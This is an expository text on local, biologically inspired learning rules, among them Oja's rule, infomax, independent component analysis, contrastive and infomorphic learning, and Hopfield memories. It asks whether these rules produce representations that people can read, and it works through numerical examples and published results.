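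The average change in w over inputs is η[Cw − (wᵀCw)w]. The first term turns and lengthens w, while the second only shortens it, and the lengthening and shortening balance exactly when w has length one. Oja proved that the component of w along any other principal direction shrinks relative to the component along the leading one, at a rate equal to the difference between their stretching factors, here 3 − 1 = 2. The weights end at (1, 1)/√2 or its negative, depending on where they started. This is the *first principal component*, the direction in which the input varies most. The output then has a variance of 3, compared with 2 for either input alone. The proof requires that one direction has strictly the largest variance and that w doesn't start at exactly a right angle to it.

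If every input is one fixed pattern plus noise of equal strength in all directions, the weights converge to the pattern, and the neuron becomes a detector for it. But several neurons that follow the rule separately on the same inputs all learn the same component. To make them learn different components, modellers add inhibitory connections between the neurons, or put the neurons in a fixed order and subtract from each one's input what the earlier ones have captured.

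### Infomax

A large variance is useful only if it comes from the input and not from noise. Information theory can separate the two. The *entropy* of an output Y is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

which measures in bits how uncertain we are about it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47. The *mutual information* between an input X and the output is

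I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains once we know the input. Imagine a neuron that fires for heads and stays silent for tails, but makes a mistake one time in ten. For a fair coin its output has an entropy of 1 bit, of which 0.47 is noise, so it carries 0.53 bits about the coin.

Ralph Linsker of IBM set out the *infomax* principle in 1987 and 1988. In *Towards an Organizing Principle for a Layered Perceptual Network*, Linsker proposed that each stage of a layered network should maximise the information its output conveys about its input, subject to certain constraints and in the presence of noise.

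If the same two inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the neuron adds Gaussian noise of variance 1 to its output, and w has length one, then the information is ½ log₂(1 + wᵀCw). Here wᵀCw is the part of the output's variance that comes from the input.

| Weights | Variance from the input | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1)/√2 | 3 | 1.00 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.79 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | 1 | 0.50 |

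The best choice is the first principal component, so Oja's rule maximises information here without computing it. This result depends on the limit on the length of the weight vector and on where the noise enters. Without the limit, the neuron can double its weights and carry 1.85 bits. If the noise enters with the inputs instead, with a variance of 1 on the first and 5 on the second, the weights (1, 1)/√2 give only 0.5 bits about the noise-free inputs, while the first input alone gives 0.79.

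The principle also predicts properties of real cells. Linsker found that when neighbouring inputs are correlated, as they are in most scenes, the optimal cells include centre-surround cells, which compare the light at one spot with the light around it and are common in the retina. Other optimal cells respond to changes over time.

### Separating mixed sources

A principal component may still combine things a person would want to keep apart. Suppose two people speak equally loudly, with voices s₁ and s₂, and one microphone records s₁ + 0.5s₂ while another records 0.5s₁ + s₂. An Oja neuron connected to both microphones learns to add their signals, so it outputs both voices at equal volume.

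*Independent component analysis* (ICA) looks for outputs that are statistically independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. For example, if two independent sources s₁ and s₂ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, the outputs (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 are uncorrelated, because both have mean zero and their product is always zero. They are still dependent, because the second is zero whenever the first is not. Each output has an entropy of 1.5 bits but the pair has only 2, so their mutual information is 1 bit, while that of the original sources is zero. Minimising the mutual information between outputs therefore recovers the sources, apart from their order, sign and scale. This fails for Gaussian sources, because after suitable rescaling, any rotation of independent Gaussian signals is also independent.

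Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski derived an ICA rule from infomax in 1995. Without noise, the mutual information between a continuous input and output can be infinite, so they maximised the entropy of the outputs instead, after passing each through a curve that keeps it within fixed limits. The entropy of two outputs together is the sum of their separate entropies minus the information they share. If the curve suits the distribution of the sources, the maximum is where the outputs share nothing. In the notation of Isomura and Toyoizumi (2016), in *A Local Learning Rule for Independent Component Analysis*, the rule is

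ΔW = η [(Wᵀ)⁻¹ − g(u)xᵀ],

where W is the table of all the weights, u = Wx holds the outputs before the curve, and g depends on the distribution one assumes for the sources. The second term is Hebbian learning with its sign reversed, and the first stops the weights from collapsing to zero.

Bell and Sejnowski used the rule to separate mixtures of up to ten speakers. In 1997 they applied it to small patches of natural photographs, and most of the resulting filters responded to edges at a particular position and orientation. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond similarly. Bruno Olshausen and David Field had obtained comparable filters from sparse coding a year earlier.

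The matrix inverse makes the rule implausible as a description of a brain. With two inputs and two neurons, the inverse term for the synapse from input 1 to neuron 1 is

w₂₂ / (w₁₁w₂₂ − w₁₂w₂₁).

To change one synapse, the rule requires the strengths of all four, and two of them are on the other neuron.

Isomura and Toyoizumi replaced the inverse with a single signal that every synapse receives. In their *error-gated Hebbian rule*,

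ΔW = η (E₀ − E(u)) g(u)xᵀ,

E(u) is the total surprise of the outputs, the sum of −log p₀(uᵢ) over all neurons, where p₀ is the assumed distribution of a source. The synapses follow a Hebbian rule when E(u) is below a constant E₀, and the rule changes sign when E(u) is above it. On average this reduces the fluctuations of E(u) around E₀. Independent outputs are seldom all surprising at once, so they keep the fluctuations small. Dopamine, noradrenaline and GABA are known to modulate Hebbian changes, so they are candidates for the shared signal in a brain.

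As a test, they mixed three pictures of animals and one of random noise into four new images, and fed these to four model neurons one pixel at a time. After 20 million steps, each neuron's output closely matched one of the originals. Three older local rules each succeeded only under restricted conditions or from some starting weights. The new rule also worked with 32 neurons and only two sources. Each neuron came to represent one source or the other, while a powerful non-local rule left the sources mixed.

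*Error-Gated Hebbian Rule* (Isomura and Toyoizumi, 2018) describes a later version with a parameter that switches the network between learning principal and independent components. Spiking neurons can also learn independent components. In *Independent Component Analysis in Spiking Neurons*, Savin, Joshi and Triesch (2010) combined spike-timing-dependent plasticity with mechanisms that regulate a neuron's total synaptic strength and its excitability. A single model neuron learned one component, and adaptive inhibition between neurons led them to learn different ones.

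Some evidence also comes from living cells. *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation* reports that networks of neurons in a dish learned to separate sources that the experimenters had mixed in the electrical stimulation. A Hebbian rule that depends on the network's state explained the synaptic changes better than the simplest Hebbian rule did. But the researchers inferred those changes by fitting a model, so the study is stronger evidence that the neurons can separate sources than that they follow any particular rule.

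### Infomax in deep networks

Adding more layers of Oja neurons achieves little, because one linear layer can do anything a stack of them can. Nonlinear versions have also been hard to stack. Illing, Gerstner and Brea (2019), in *Biologically plausible deep learning*, tested how much a single hidden layer gains from such rules. They trained the hidden weights on handwritten digits using principal components, independent components or sparse coding, then trained a classifier on the hidden layer's output. When every hidden unit was connected to the whole image, independent components did no better than principal components, and large hidden layers with fixed random weights did better than sparse coding.

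When each unit took input from only a small patch of the image, a classifier using independent components reached 98.8 per cent accuracy, the same as backpropagation. Fixed Gabor filters, which are striped edge detectors, gave 98.9 per cent, and random weights gave 98.4 per cent. Digits are an easy test, and Gabor filters build in some knowledge about images, but learning independent features still gave the classifier little advantage over fixed ones.

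A more successful approach uses prediction. *Contrastive predictive coding* (CPC), which Aaron van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a network to take one patch of an image, or one stretch of a recording, and pick out the representation of a later one from a set of candidates. The wrong candidates, called negative samples, come from elsewhere in the data. The network scores each candidate and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct candidate scores 2 and three wrong ones score 0, the correct one gets a probability of 0.71, and the loss is −log₂ 0.71 = 0.49 bits. If that were the average loss, the two representations would share at least log₂ 4 − 0.49 = 1.51 bits of information, provided that the negative samples were drawn independently.

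CPC normally relies on backpropagation through the whole network. Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling (2019), in *Putting An End to End-to-End*, introduced *Greedy InfoMax*, which splits the network into modules, gives each one its own CPC loss and sends no error signals between them. They trained a 50-layer network in three modules on STL-10, a collection of mostly unlabelled images, and then trained a linear classifier on the finished representation. The classifier labelled 81.9 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 80.5 per cent for ordinary CPC, a difference well within the variation between runs. The same network trained with labels alone reached 71.4 per cent, probably because there were so few labelled images.

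On speech, Greedy InfoMax identified the speaker 99.4 per cent of the time. It identified the speech sound only 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 77.7 per cent for training with labels. Löwe and colleagues suggest that the method favours properties that hold for a whole recording. That makes sense, because neighbouring stretches of speech always share a speaker but often contain different sounds.

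The image result doesn't carry over to every contrastive method. *LoCo* (2020) made the same changes to SimCLR, a stronger method, and found a significant loss in performance. Greedy InfoMax also uses backpropagation inside each module and has to compare the correct candidate with stored negative samples.

Illing, Ventura and colleagues (2020), in *Local plasticity rules can learn deep representations using self-supervised contrastive predictions*, removed both requirements with a rule called CLAPP. They imagine an animal that looks at one object for a while and then shifts its gaze to another. Each layer predicts its own next activity. The prediction should be right while the gaze stays on the object and wrong just after it moves, so CLAPP replaces the estimate of mutual information with a yes-or-no question about whether the gaze moved. The main weight update is

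Δw<sub>ji</sub> = γ d<sub>j</sub> ρ′(a<sub>j</sub>) x<sub>i</sub>.

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the input to the synapse, ρ′(a<sub>j</sub>) is the slope of the receiving neuron's activation function, and d<sub>j</sub> is the prediction of that neuron's activity, which arrives at its dendrites. The factor γ is the same for the whole layer. It is positive while the gaze stays still, negative after it moves, and zero if the layer already gives a sufficiently confident correct answer. No neuron therefore has to receive its own error signal. A second update trains neurons to make better predictions and uses separate feedback connections to avoid weight transport.

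On STL-10, with a six-layer network, the accuracies were:

| Training method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| CPC with full backpropagation | 81.1 |
| Greedy InfoMax, one layer per module | 75.6 |
| CLAPP | 73.6 |
| Backpropagation with labels only | 73.2 |
| Random weights | 21.8 |

Most of the performance gap between CLAPP and CPC comes from blocking error signals between layers, which lowers performance by about five points. Handling one input at a time lowers it by a little over one point. The simulations reuse the same weights across the image and have no spikes, so some objections to CLAPP's biological plausibility remain.

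Accuracy improved with depth up to the fifth layer, which has been difficult to achieve with simpler Hebbian rules. Illing and colleagues also looked at the patches that excited randomly chosen units most. In the first layer these were stripes or plain colours, in the third they included grass and parts of vehicles, and in the last they were specific parts of objects, such as a wheel touching the road. An untrained network showed no clear progression. This is encouraging for anyone who wants readable features, but the patches that excite a unit most may not show everything it responds to, as was the case with the polysemantic units in InceptionV1.

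### Does informative mean readable?

Mutual information doesn't change when we recode the output reversibly. For the two sources that are each +1 or −1, one pair of neurons could output s₁ and s₂, while another outputs (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2. Both pairs carry 2 bits about the sources, as does a single neuron whose output numbers the four possible combinations in an arbitrary order. A person would find the first code easiest to read, but maximising information doesn't favour it.

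Noise removes some of these ties. In the infomax example, doubling the weights increased the information because the noise entered afterwards and stayed the same size. But many ties remain. With two neurons, noise of variance 1 on each and the same Gaussian inputs as before, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) together carry ½ log₂ 8 = 1.5 bits. The weights (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 carry the same amount, although the first pair outputs the inputs separately and the second outputs their sum and difference.

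Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, tested what this means for methods like CPC. They split images of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves and trained networks to maximise an estimate of the information shared by the representations of the two halves. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the digit from the representation of the top half. A linear classifier given the pixels instead was right about 85 per cent of the time.

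They first used networks that are reversible by design, so the true mutual information was at its maximum before, during and after training. The linear classifier's accuracy rose anyway. They then trained another reversible network to make the classifier fail. The classifier's accuracy fell below its accuracy on raw pixels, even though the network preserved all the information. They compare this to a compressed PNG file, which contains everything in the picture but would be very hard to classify from its bits.

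If information didn't produce the useful representations in these experiments, they came partly from the way information was estimated and partly from the type of network. A simple scoring function gave better representations than a more flexible one, although the flexible one gave a more accurate estimate. Convolutional networks were clearly better for classification than fully connected ones trained to the same estimated information, although the two types did equally well when trained with labels.

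These results make it doubtful that Greedy InfoMax works because it preserves information. Comparing neighbouring patches and using a network suited to images may matter more. But the experiments are small, and they measure how well a linear classifier performs on a representation, not how easily a person can interpret it.

Independence separated the speakers' voices, which mixed linearly, but it does not identify the sources when the mixing can be any reversible function, as Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999. One counterexample starts with two independent continuous sources and transforms each one separately so that it follows a standard Gaussian distribution. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees then produces two signals that are still independent, although each is a mixture of both sources. Someone who sees only the inputs and knows only that the sources are independent cannot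 rule out that these signals are the sources.

Further assumptions can make nonlinear separation possible. In 2016, Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka did this using changes in the data over time. Löwe and colleagues report that their method contrasts patches much as CPC does and recovers components such as the edge filters of early vision.

Defenders of infomax can reply that it never relied on information alone. In 1992 Linsker described it as choosing from a set of allowed mappings, and his first statement of it already included constraints and noise. Tschannen and colleagues acknowledge this too. I think the reply is correct, but it means that readable features come mostly from the constraints. Noise and the limit on length gave us the principal component, and the assumption of linear, non-Gaussian mixing made the voices separable. Sparse coding adds the assumption that only a few elements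 are active at once. In *What Should a Neuron Aim For?*, Schneider, Neuhaus and colleagues (2024) specify which inputs a neuron's information should come from.

A constraint helps only if it matches how the input arose. Isomura and Toyoizumi made their inputs by adding their four pictures together, so a linear network could separate them, and they could compare each output with an original. In an ordinary photograph, objects hide one another instead of adding together, and nobody has a list of the true sources to check learned features against.

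## Can each neuron be given a learning goal that people can read?

Infomax rewards a neuron for how much information it passes on, but cortical pyramidal cells receive two kinds of input, sensory signals and context, on separate dendrites. A learning goal for such a cell could say how to combine them, for example "pass on the information that the sensory input and the context share". Researchers in Göttingen have built artificial units called *infomorphic neurons* that learn from goals like this. Writing such a goal as a formula requires a way to divide information by its source.

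### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed such a method, *partial information decomposition*, in 2010. Let R be a unit's main ("receptive") input, C its context and Y its output. The information that R and C together carry about Y has four parts:

- U<sub>R</sub>, which only R provides (unique to R)
- U<sub>C</sub>, which only C provides (unique to C)
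- Red, which either input provides by itself (redundant)
- Syn, which appears only when we know both inputs (synergistic)

Ordinary mutual information gives three equations for them:

- I(Y; R, C) = U<sub>R</sub> + U<sub>C</sub> + Red + Syn
- I(Y; R) = U<sub>R</sub> + Red
- I(Y; C) = U<sub>C</sub> + Red

Suppose R and C are both copies of one coin toss, and Y repeats it. Each input alone gives 1 bit of information about Y, and the two together give no more, so the whole bit is redundant. Now suppose R and C are separate coin tosses, and Y is their *exclusive-or*, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Either toss alone gives no information about Y, but both together determine it, so the bit is synergistic.

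If no part can be negative, the three equations determine all four parts in these two cases. In general they don't, because there are more unknowns than equations. Adding the last two equations and subtracting the first gives Red − Syn, which is 1 for the copied bit and −1 for exclusive-or. The difference is 0 for an output that contains one bit of each kind, but also for an output with neither. Separating the parts requires an additional definition, usually of redundancy, and theorists disagree about which one to use.

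### From coherent infomax to a general goal

Jim Kay and William Phillips had been writing goals for units with two kinds of input since the 1990s, before the decomposition existed. In their *coherent infomax*, a unit should mainly transmit information from its driving input that the context supports. It may also transmit some information found only in the driving input, but it should transmit little that comes only from the context. Their formula was

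F = [I(Y; R) − I(Y; R|C)] + Φ I(Y; R|C),

where I(Y; R|C) is what R tells us about Y once we know C, and Φ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Wibral, Priesemann and colleagues (2015), in *Partial Information Decomposition as a Unified Approach*, a paper that Kay and Phillips co-authored, rewrote this as

F = Red + Φ U<sub>R</sub> − (1 − Φ) Syn.

The penalty on synergy fits the stated aims, although it was not one of them, because a unit that conveyed synergistic information would be using the context as a second driving input. But the penalty also makes it hard for a unit to learn the exclusive-or of its drive and its context. Even the most general version of Kay and Phillips's formula cannot reward both redundancy and synergy while penalising both kinds of unique information.

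Wibral and colleagues therefore proposed giving each part its own weight:

G = Γ<sub>R</sub>U<sub>R</sub> + Γ<sub>C</sub>U<sub>C</sub> + Γ<sub>red</sub>Red + Γ<sub>syn</sub>Syn + Γ<sub>res</sub>H(Y|R, C).

The last term is the *residual* entropy, the randomness in the output that neither input explains. A positive weight rewards a part and a negative weight penalises it. Ordinary infomax about R has weights of 1 on U<sub>R</sub> and Red and 0 elsewhere, so it rewards information about R equally whether or not C also provides it.

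### One update

*A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning* (Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues, 2025) turns this goal into a learning rule. In a small example, a unit has two receptive inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its context is a label that always equals x₁, so x₂ is irrelevant to the label. The weights are 1 and 0.5, so r = x₁ + 0.5x₂. The unit fires with probability σ(r), where σ is the same curve as in forward-forward. For simplicity, the label affects only learning here, but in the published networks it usually has a small effect on firing too.

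With redundancy as its only goal, the unit fires 72 per cent of the time when the label is +1 and 28 per cent when it is −1. Since r determines the label in this example, the redundant information is all the information the output carries about the label, which is 0.145 bits. Another 0.035 bits are unique to the receptive input and concern x₂. The remaining 0.82 bits of the output's entropy are random.

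After a batch of examples, the unit counts how often each combination of r and label occurred, and changes its receptive weights by

Δw = η × the average of f(r, c) A′ x,

where A′ is the slope of the unit's activation function with respect to r (1 here). The factor f depends on the goal, on the current r and c, and on the counts for the whole batch. In this example it is 1.36 × p(1 − p), where p is the firing probability, with a minus sign if the label is −1. The number 1.36 is log₂(0.72/0.28), which measures how strongly firing currently indicates the label.

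| x₁, x₂ | Label | Firing probability | f | Effect on w₁ | Effect on w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | +1 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| +1, −1 | +1 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.32 | −0.32 |
| −1, +1 | −1 | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.32 | −0.32 |
| −1, −1 | −1 | 0.18 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average | | | | 0.26 | −0.06 |

With a step size of 1, the weights become 1.26 and 0.44, which raises the redundant information to 0.222 bits and lowers the unique information to 0.024 bits. If the goal had been unique information, the same four examples would have lowered w₁ by 0.02 and raised w₂ by 0.14. The goal therefore determines which property of the input the unit learns to represent, and we can tell which property from the name of the term.

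### Three small tasks

Makkeh and colleagues tested the rule on three tasks, changing mainly the inputs and the weights in the goal. For handwritten digits they used a single layer of ten units. Each unit received the whole image as its receptive input and, during training, a signal indicating whether the image showed its digit. The goal gave redundancy a weight of 1, and gave both unique terms and synergy weights of 0.1 to prevent units from always giving the same output. The network reached 89.7 per cent accuracy on new images, compared with 91.9 per cent for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. With the label signal switched off for testing, each unit computes the same function as logistic regression, so the comparison tests only how well the rule finds the input weights.

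In the second task, eight units received images of eight horizontal bars, each present or absent at random. Each unit's context was the recent output of the other seven, and its goal was to maximize unique receptive information. Almost every unit came to represent a different bar. Learning failed because two units had learned the same bar, and both then had low unique information and high redundancy. Someone monitoring these terms could spot the failure without looking at the weights.

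The code was so readable partly because of restrictions on what a unit can compute, as with principal and independent components. The goal alone would also allow a unit to signal the exclusive-or of two bars, which could provide a full bit that no other unit provides. But each unit in this network adds up its receptive inputs, and its context can only strengthen or weaken its response to the sum, so it can't compute an exclusive-or.

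The third task was a memory like Hopfield's, with 100 units. Each unit received one element of a pattern as its receptive input and the outputs of the other 99 as its context. Rewarding redundancy trains the recurrent connections to predict each unit's receptive input. The network stored 35 patterns, compared with 14 for a classical Hopfield network of the same size, and it also did better when up to 40 per cent of the elements in the starting pattern were set at random. But it couldn't reliably store just a few patterns, because many units then receive the same value in every pattern and their receptive input carries no information.

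### Why hidden units need a third input

In the digit network, each unit had its own digit to detect, but hidden units have no such assignment. If every hidden unit maximises the redundancy between the image and the whole label, many of them will learn similar things. If each instead maximises the information unique to it, as in the bars task, they will divide up the image without regard to the label.

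Schneider and colleagues therefore gave each hidden unit a feedforward input F (the image), a context C (the label) and a lateral input L (the outputs of other units in its layer). Backpropagation supplies this information implicitly, because a unit's error signal depends on what the rest of the network already does. With three inputs, the decomposition has 18 parts plus the residual. The researchers reasoned that a unit should maximise just one of these parts, the information that F and C both provide but L doesn't.

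With this goal, a network with one hidden layer of 100 units classified 92.8 per cent of MNIST digits correctly. The researchers then searched for better values of the weights in the goal, training a network for each candidate and keeping the values that gave the highest validation accuracy. This raised accuracy to 94.9 per cent, about the same as backpropagation at this size. Accuracy fell when the layer grew beyond 500 units, probably because too many units were adjusting to one another. Limiting each unit to 100 lateral connections helped, and a network with 2,000 units reached 97.5 per cent, compared with 98.0 for backpropagation.

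To find out which parts of the optimised goal mattered, Schneider and colleagues set its weights to zero one at a time, and then cumulatively, starting with the least important. Four were crucial:

| Information in the unit's output | Weight |
|---|---|
| In the image and the label, but not in other units | 0.98 |
| In the image and other units, but not in the label | −0.99 |
| In the image, the label and other units | 0.33 |
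| Available by combining the image with the label, and also by combining it with other units | −0.97 |

The first three terms are easy to put into words. A unit should find relevant information that the others have missed, avoid repeating irrelevant information and, to a lesser extent, repeat relevant information. The last term is much harder to interpret, although removing it also hurt performance. A goal with 19 weights can be precise but unintuitive, and the designers had not thought of this term when they reasoned about what a unit should do.

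On CIFAR-10, a separate search produced a goal that reached 42.5 per cent accuracy with 100 hidden units, compared with 42.2 per cent for backpropagation in the same network. The goal optimised for digits reached 41.1 per cent. The two most important terms for photographs were relevant information that other units also carry and relevant information that they don't, and the weights favoured units repeating information over dividing it among themselves. Both methods may have reached the limit of what 100 units in one fully connected layer can do. The result is therefore weak evidence that such goals would match backpropagation in a network suited to images, where backpropagation was more than twice as accurate in Chen's tests.

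These results also depend on two kinds of information from outside the unit. The search for goal weights used the whole network's accuracy, so only the learning that followed was local. In the main experiments, every hidden unit also received the correct label directly. When the researchers replaced the label with feedback from the output layer, performance was worse with 100 units but solid in larger layers. Preliminary networks with two hidden layers, of 1,600 and 400 units, reached 97.7 per cent accuracy on digits with both label and feedback as context. That is only 0.2 percentage points above the single layer of 2,000 units, so it is still unclear whether the method benefits much from depth.

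### A larger memory

In November 2025, Blümel, Schneider and colleagues returned to the memory task in *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks*. They first applied the decomposition to a classical Hopfield network of 500 units, trained with a Hebbian rule. While the network held fewer than about 0.14 patterns per unit, the recurrent input and the correct pattern carried highly redundant information about its outputs. Above that load, recall failed, and information unique to the recurrent input replaced the redundant information.

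They then trained networks of 100 units to maximise redundancy. These stored 1.59 patterns per unit, more than four times the earlier infomorphic result and eleven times the classical one. The goal was much the same as in the earlier version, but the new networks used a simpler activation function and a smoother way of estimating probabilities. Optimising the goal raised capacity to 1.70, still short of the theoretical limit of 2.

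The capacity test started each network in a complete, correct pattern and checked whether it stayed there. An associative memory should also restore damaged patterns. Above about 0.8 patterns per unit, networks trained with any of the high-capacity methods that Blümel and colleagues tested, including their own, almost entirely lost this ability. The figure of 1.59 therefore measures how many patterns a network can hold, and the number it can usefully recover from a partial cue is much smaller.

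The experiment also doesn't show that training needs the decomposition. Maximising ordinary mutual information between the output and the target pattern stored 1.62 patterns per unit, slightly more than maximising redundancy. Blümel and colleagues explain that this information is the sum of redundancy and information unique to the target, and that below capacity nearly all of it is redundant. In their view, the simpler goal works because it increases redundancy indirectly. This is plausible, but the two goals are almost identical wherever the memory works, so the experiment can't establish which is the underlying principle. Blümel and colleagues also prove that successful recall in such a network requires maximal redundancy. High redundancy is therefore a reliable sign that a memory works, but finding it in a working memory does little to explain how the weights achieve recall.

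In the search for optimised goals, one of the two best goals penalised information unique to the target, with a weight of −0.27, while the other rewarded it with a weight of 0.48, nearly twice its weight on redundancy. Their capacities were 1.68 and 1.70, a difference within the measurement uncertainty. If weights of opposite sign can produce equally good memories, we should also be careful about inferring a unit's purpose from the weights that a search finds.

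### How much of the goal is readable?

All these networks use the same definition of redundancy, which Makkeh and colleagues introduced in 2021. They chose it because it is differentiable, so a unit can improve its goal by gradient steps. It is the average of

log₂ [p(y | r or c) / p(y)],

where "r or c" means we know only that at least one of the two inputs has its observed value. For the copied bit this gives 1 bit of redundancy, as it should. For exclusive-or, suppose R is 0 and C is 1, so Y is 1. Three combinations satisfy "R is 0 or C is 1", and Y is 1 in only one of them. The probability of the true output falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the redundancy is log₂(2/3) = −0.585 bits. The three equations then assign 0.585 bits of unique information to each input and only 0.415 bits to synergy.

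These numbers add up to 1 bit, but they conflict with the plain meaning of the words, since neither input alone gives any information about the output. Wibral and colleagues had noted that theorists typically require every part to be positive to count as information. Makkeh and colleagues accept negative values and describe the negative unique information in their overloaded memories as misinformative. The definitions also disagree in less extreme cases. For the logical AND of two coin tosses, this formula gives 0.12 bits of redundancy, while three other measures that Wibral and colleagues discuss give 0.31. Blümel and colleagues found the same overall pattern in the classical Hopfield network with other measures, so that analysis doesn't depend on the choice of measure. But they didn't train networks with those measures, and a goal such as "maximise unique information" may mean something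 else under a different definition.

The rule is local, because each unit uses only signals that it receives or produces, but it is computationally demanding. With three inputs divided into 20 levels each, a unit must track 8,000 combinations to calculate its update. Schneider and colleagues consider such gradients "almost certainly too complex" for biological tissue to implement directly. They suggest that neurons might optimize similar objectives through simpler rules, but nobody has derived a simple synaptic rule from these goals or shown that cortical neurons learn according to them.

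Schneider and colleagues distinguish their kind of interpretability from explaining how a network solves a specific task. Their goals specify what kind of information a unit should carry. In the single-layer digit network, for example, a unit's goal is to respond to whatever in the image agrees with its label. To find out which strokes it uses to recognise a 4, we still have to look at its weights, which Makkeh and colleagues plotted as images. Logistic regression produced similar images without any such goal.

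## Does the learning rule leave a recognisable mark on what a network represents?

Infomorphic units and logistic regression learned similar images of each digit, although their learning rules were different. The images were easy to compare by eye because both systems had one unit per digit and the same pixels as input. Most pairs of networks have no such correspondence between units, and a network and a brain certainly don't. To find out whether different rules produce different representations, researchers therefore need measures that don't depend on matching individual units.

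### Comparing systems that share no units

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) checks whether two systems treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Suppose we show pictures of a cat, a dog and a car to a network layer with three units, and to a person in an fMRI scanner. We measure four *voxels* in the person's brain, which are the small blocks of tissue that fMRI can resolve.

| Image | Activity of the units | Activity of the voxels |
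|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Dog | 1, 3, 2 | 4, 2, 3, 1 |
| Car | 3, 2, 1 | 2, 4, 1, 3 |

Within each system, we calculate the distance between the responses to every pair of images. A common distance measure is one minus the correlation. It is 0 for response patterns that rise and fall together and 2 for exact opposites.

| Pair | Distance in the network | Distance in the brain |
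|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Cat and car | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Dog and car | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The RSA score is the rank correlation between the two columns of distances. The cat and the dog are the most similar pair in both systems, but the order of the other two pairs is reversed, so the score is 0.5. If the whole order were the same, the score would be 1.

*Procrustes distance* instead rotates one system's set of activity patterns to match the other's as closely as possible, then measures the remaining mismatch. One version expresses this mismatch as an angle in radians, from 0 for a perfect match to 1.57 (a right angle) for no match.

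### What theory predicts for wide networks

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *The Influence of Learning Rule on Representation Dynamics in Wide Neural Networks*, derived how several learning rules change the similarity between each layer's activity for every pair of inputs. These similarities form a table much like the one in RSA. They studied networks with infinitely many units per layer, in which the effects of individual random weights average out and the course of learning becomes predictable. For a network with N units per layer, the error in these predictions shrinks as 1/√N.

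Leaving out the scaling factors, the output f for an input μ changes at the rate

df<sub>μ</sub>/dt = Σ<sub>ν</sub> K<sub>μν</sub> Δ<sub>ν</sub>, where K<sub>μν</sub> = Σ<sub>ℓ</sub> G<sub>μν</sub><sup>ℓ+1</sup> Φ<sub>μν</sub><sup>ℓ</sup>.

Here Δ<sub>ν</sub> is the error on training input ν (target minus output), and Φ<sup>ℓ</sup> is the similarity between the activity that inputs μ and ν produce in layer ℓ. G<sup>ℓ+1</sup> measures how well the error signal the rule sends to the next layer agrees with the true error signal. Training on one input therefore changes the response to another through the layers that represent the two inputs as similar and receive a useful error signal.

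We can check this on the two-input network with the single input (1, 2). The output weights contribute 1.0² + 0.5² = 1.25 to K under both backpropagation and feedback alignment. For the weights into the hidden units, the similarity is 1² + 2² = 5. Backpropagation multiplies this by 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.8, whereas feedback alignment with feedback weights of 0.5 and 0.3 multiplies it by 0.28. K is therefore 5.25 for backpropagation and 2.65 for feedback alignment. With an error of 0.4 and a step size of 0.1, the output rises by about 0.21 under backpropagation and 0.11 under feedback alignment, which matches the earlier results of 0.81 and 0.71.

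If a very wide network starts with feedback weights that are independent of its forward weights, the number corresponding to 0.28 starts at zero. Whether it changes during training depends on the initial scale of the network's output. In the *lazy* regime, the hidden activity hardly changes, so the number stays at zero and the network learns only through its output weights. Networks trained with direct feedback alignment or a Hebbian rule also learn only through their output weights in this regime. Backpropagation uses the earlier weights too, but the hidden representations still barely change. RSA on the hidden layers would show almost no difference between these rules, even though the networks learn in different ways.

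In the *rich* regime, the hidden representations adapt to the task, and they do differ between learning rules. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained networks with 2,000 hidden units on ten random inputs and tracked how closely K matched the pattern of the targets. Feedback alignment started with the poorest match but ended with a better one than backpropagation. It also changed the representations more when the feedback weights were initially less correlated with the forward weights, which Bordelon and Pehlevan call counterintuitive.

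With the Hebbian rule, the hidden representations mostly followed the input statistics, and most learning about the task happened in the last layer. This makes sense because the rule multiplies each Hebbian update by the squared error. The network learns more from examples it gets wrong, but squaring removes information about whether the output was too high or too low.

### Recognising the rule in simulated experiments

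Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, tested whether an experimenter could infer the learning rule from measurements of a network. They trained 1,056 networks with four rules. Two were gradient descent with momentum and Adam, which are versions of backpropagation that set their step sizes differently. The others were feedback alignment and *information alignment*, which learns its feedback weights partly by Hebbian updates. They used each rule to train 22 combinations of architecture and task, with twelve settings of batch size and random seeds for each. The tasks included classifying photographs, learning from photographs without labels and recognising speech.

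During training, they recorded quantities that a neuroscientist might hope to measure: the weights (which stand for synaptic strengths), the activity of the units, and how much each layer's output changed when its input changed. They reduced these to statistics for each layer, such as the mean, variance and skew, and trained simple classifiers to identify the learning rule from how the statistics changed over time. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

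The best classifier, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), hardly ever mistook one rule for another. The classifiers were more likely to confuse the two versions of backpropagation than the two alignment rules. The random forest did nearly as well on architectures absent from its training data, but worse when it had to generalise from labelled to unlabelled tasks, or from deep networks to shallow ones. Differences in performance can't fully explain the result, because gradient descent with momentum and information alignment reached similar accuracy on ImageNet and were still easy to tell apart.

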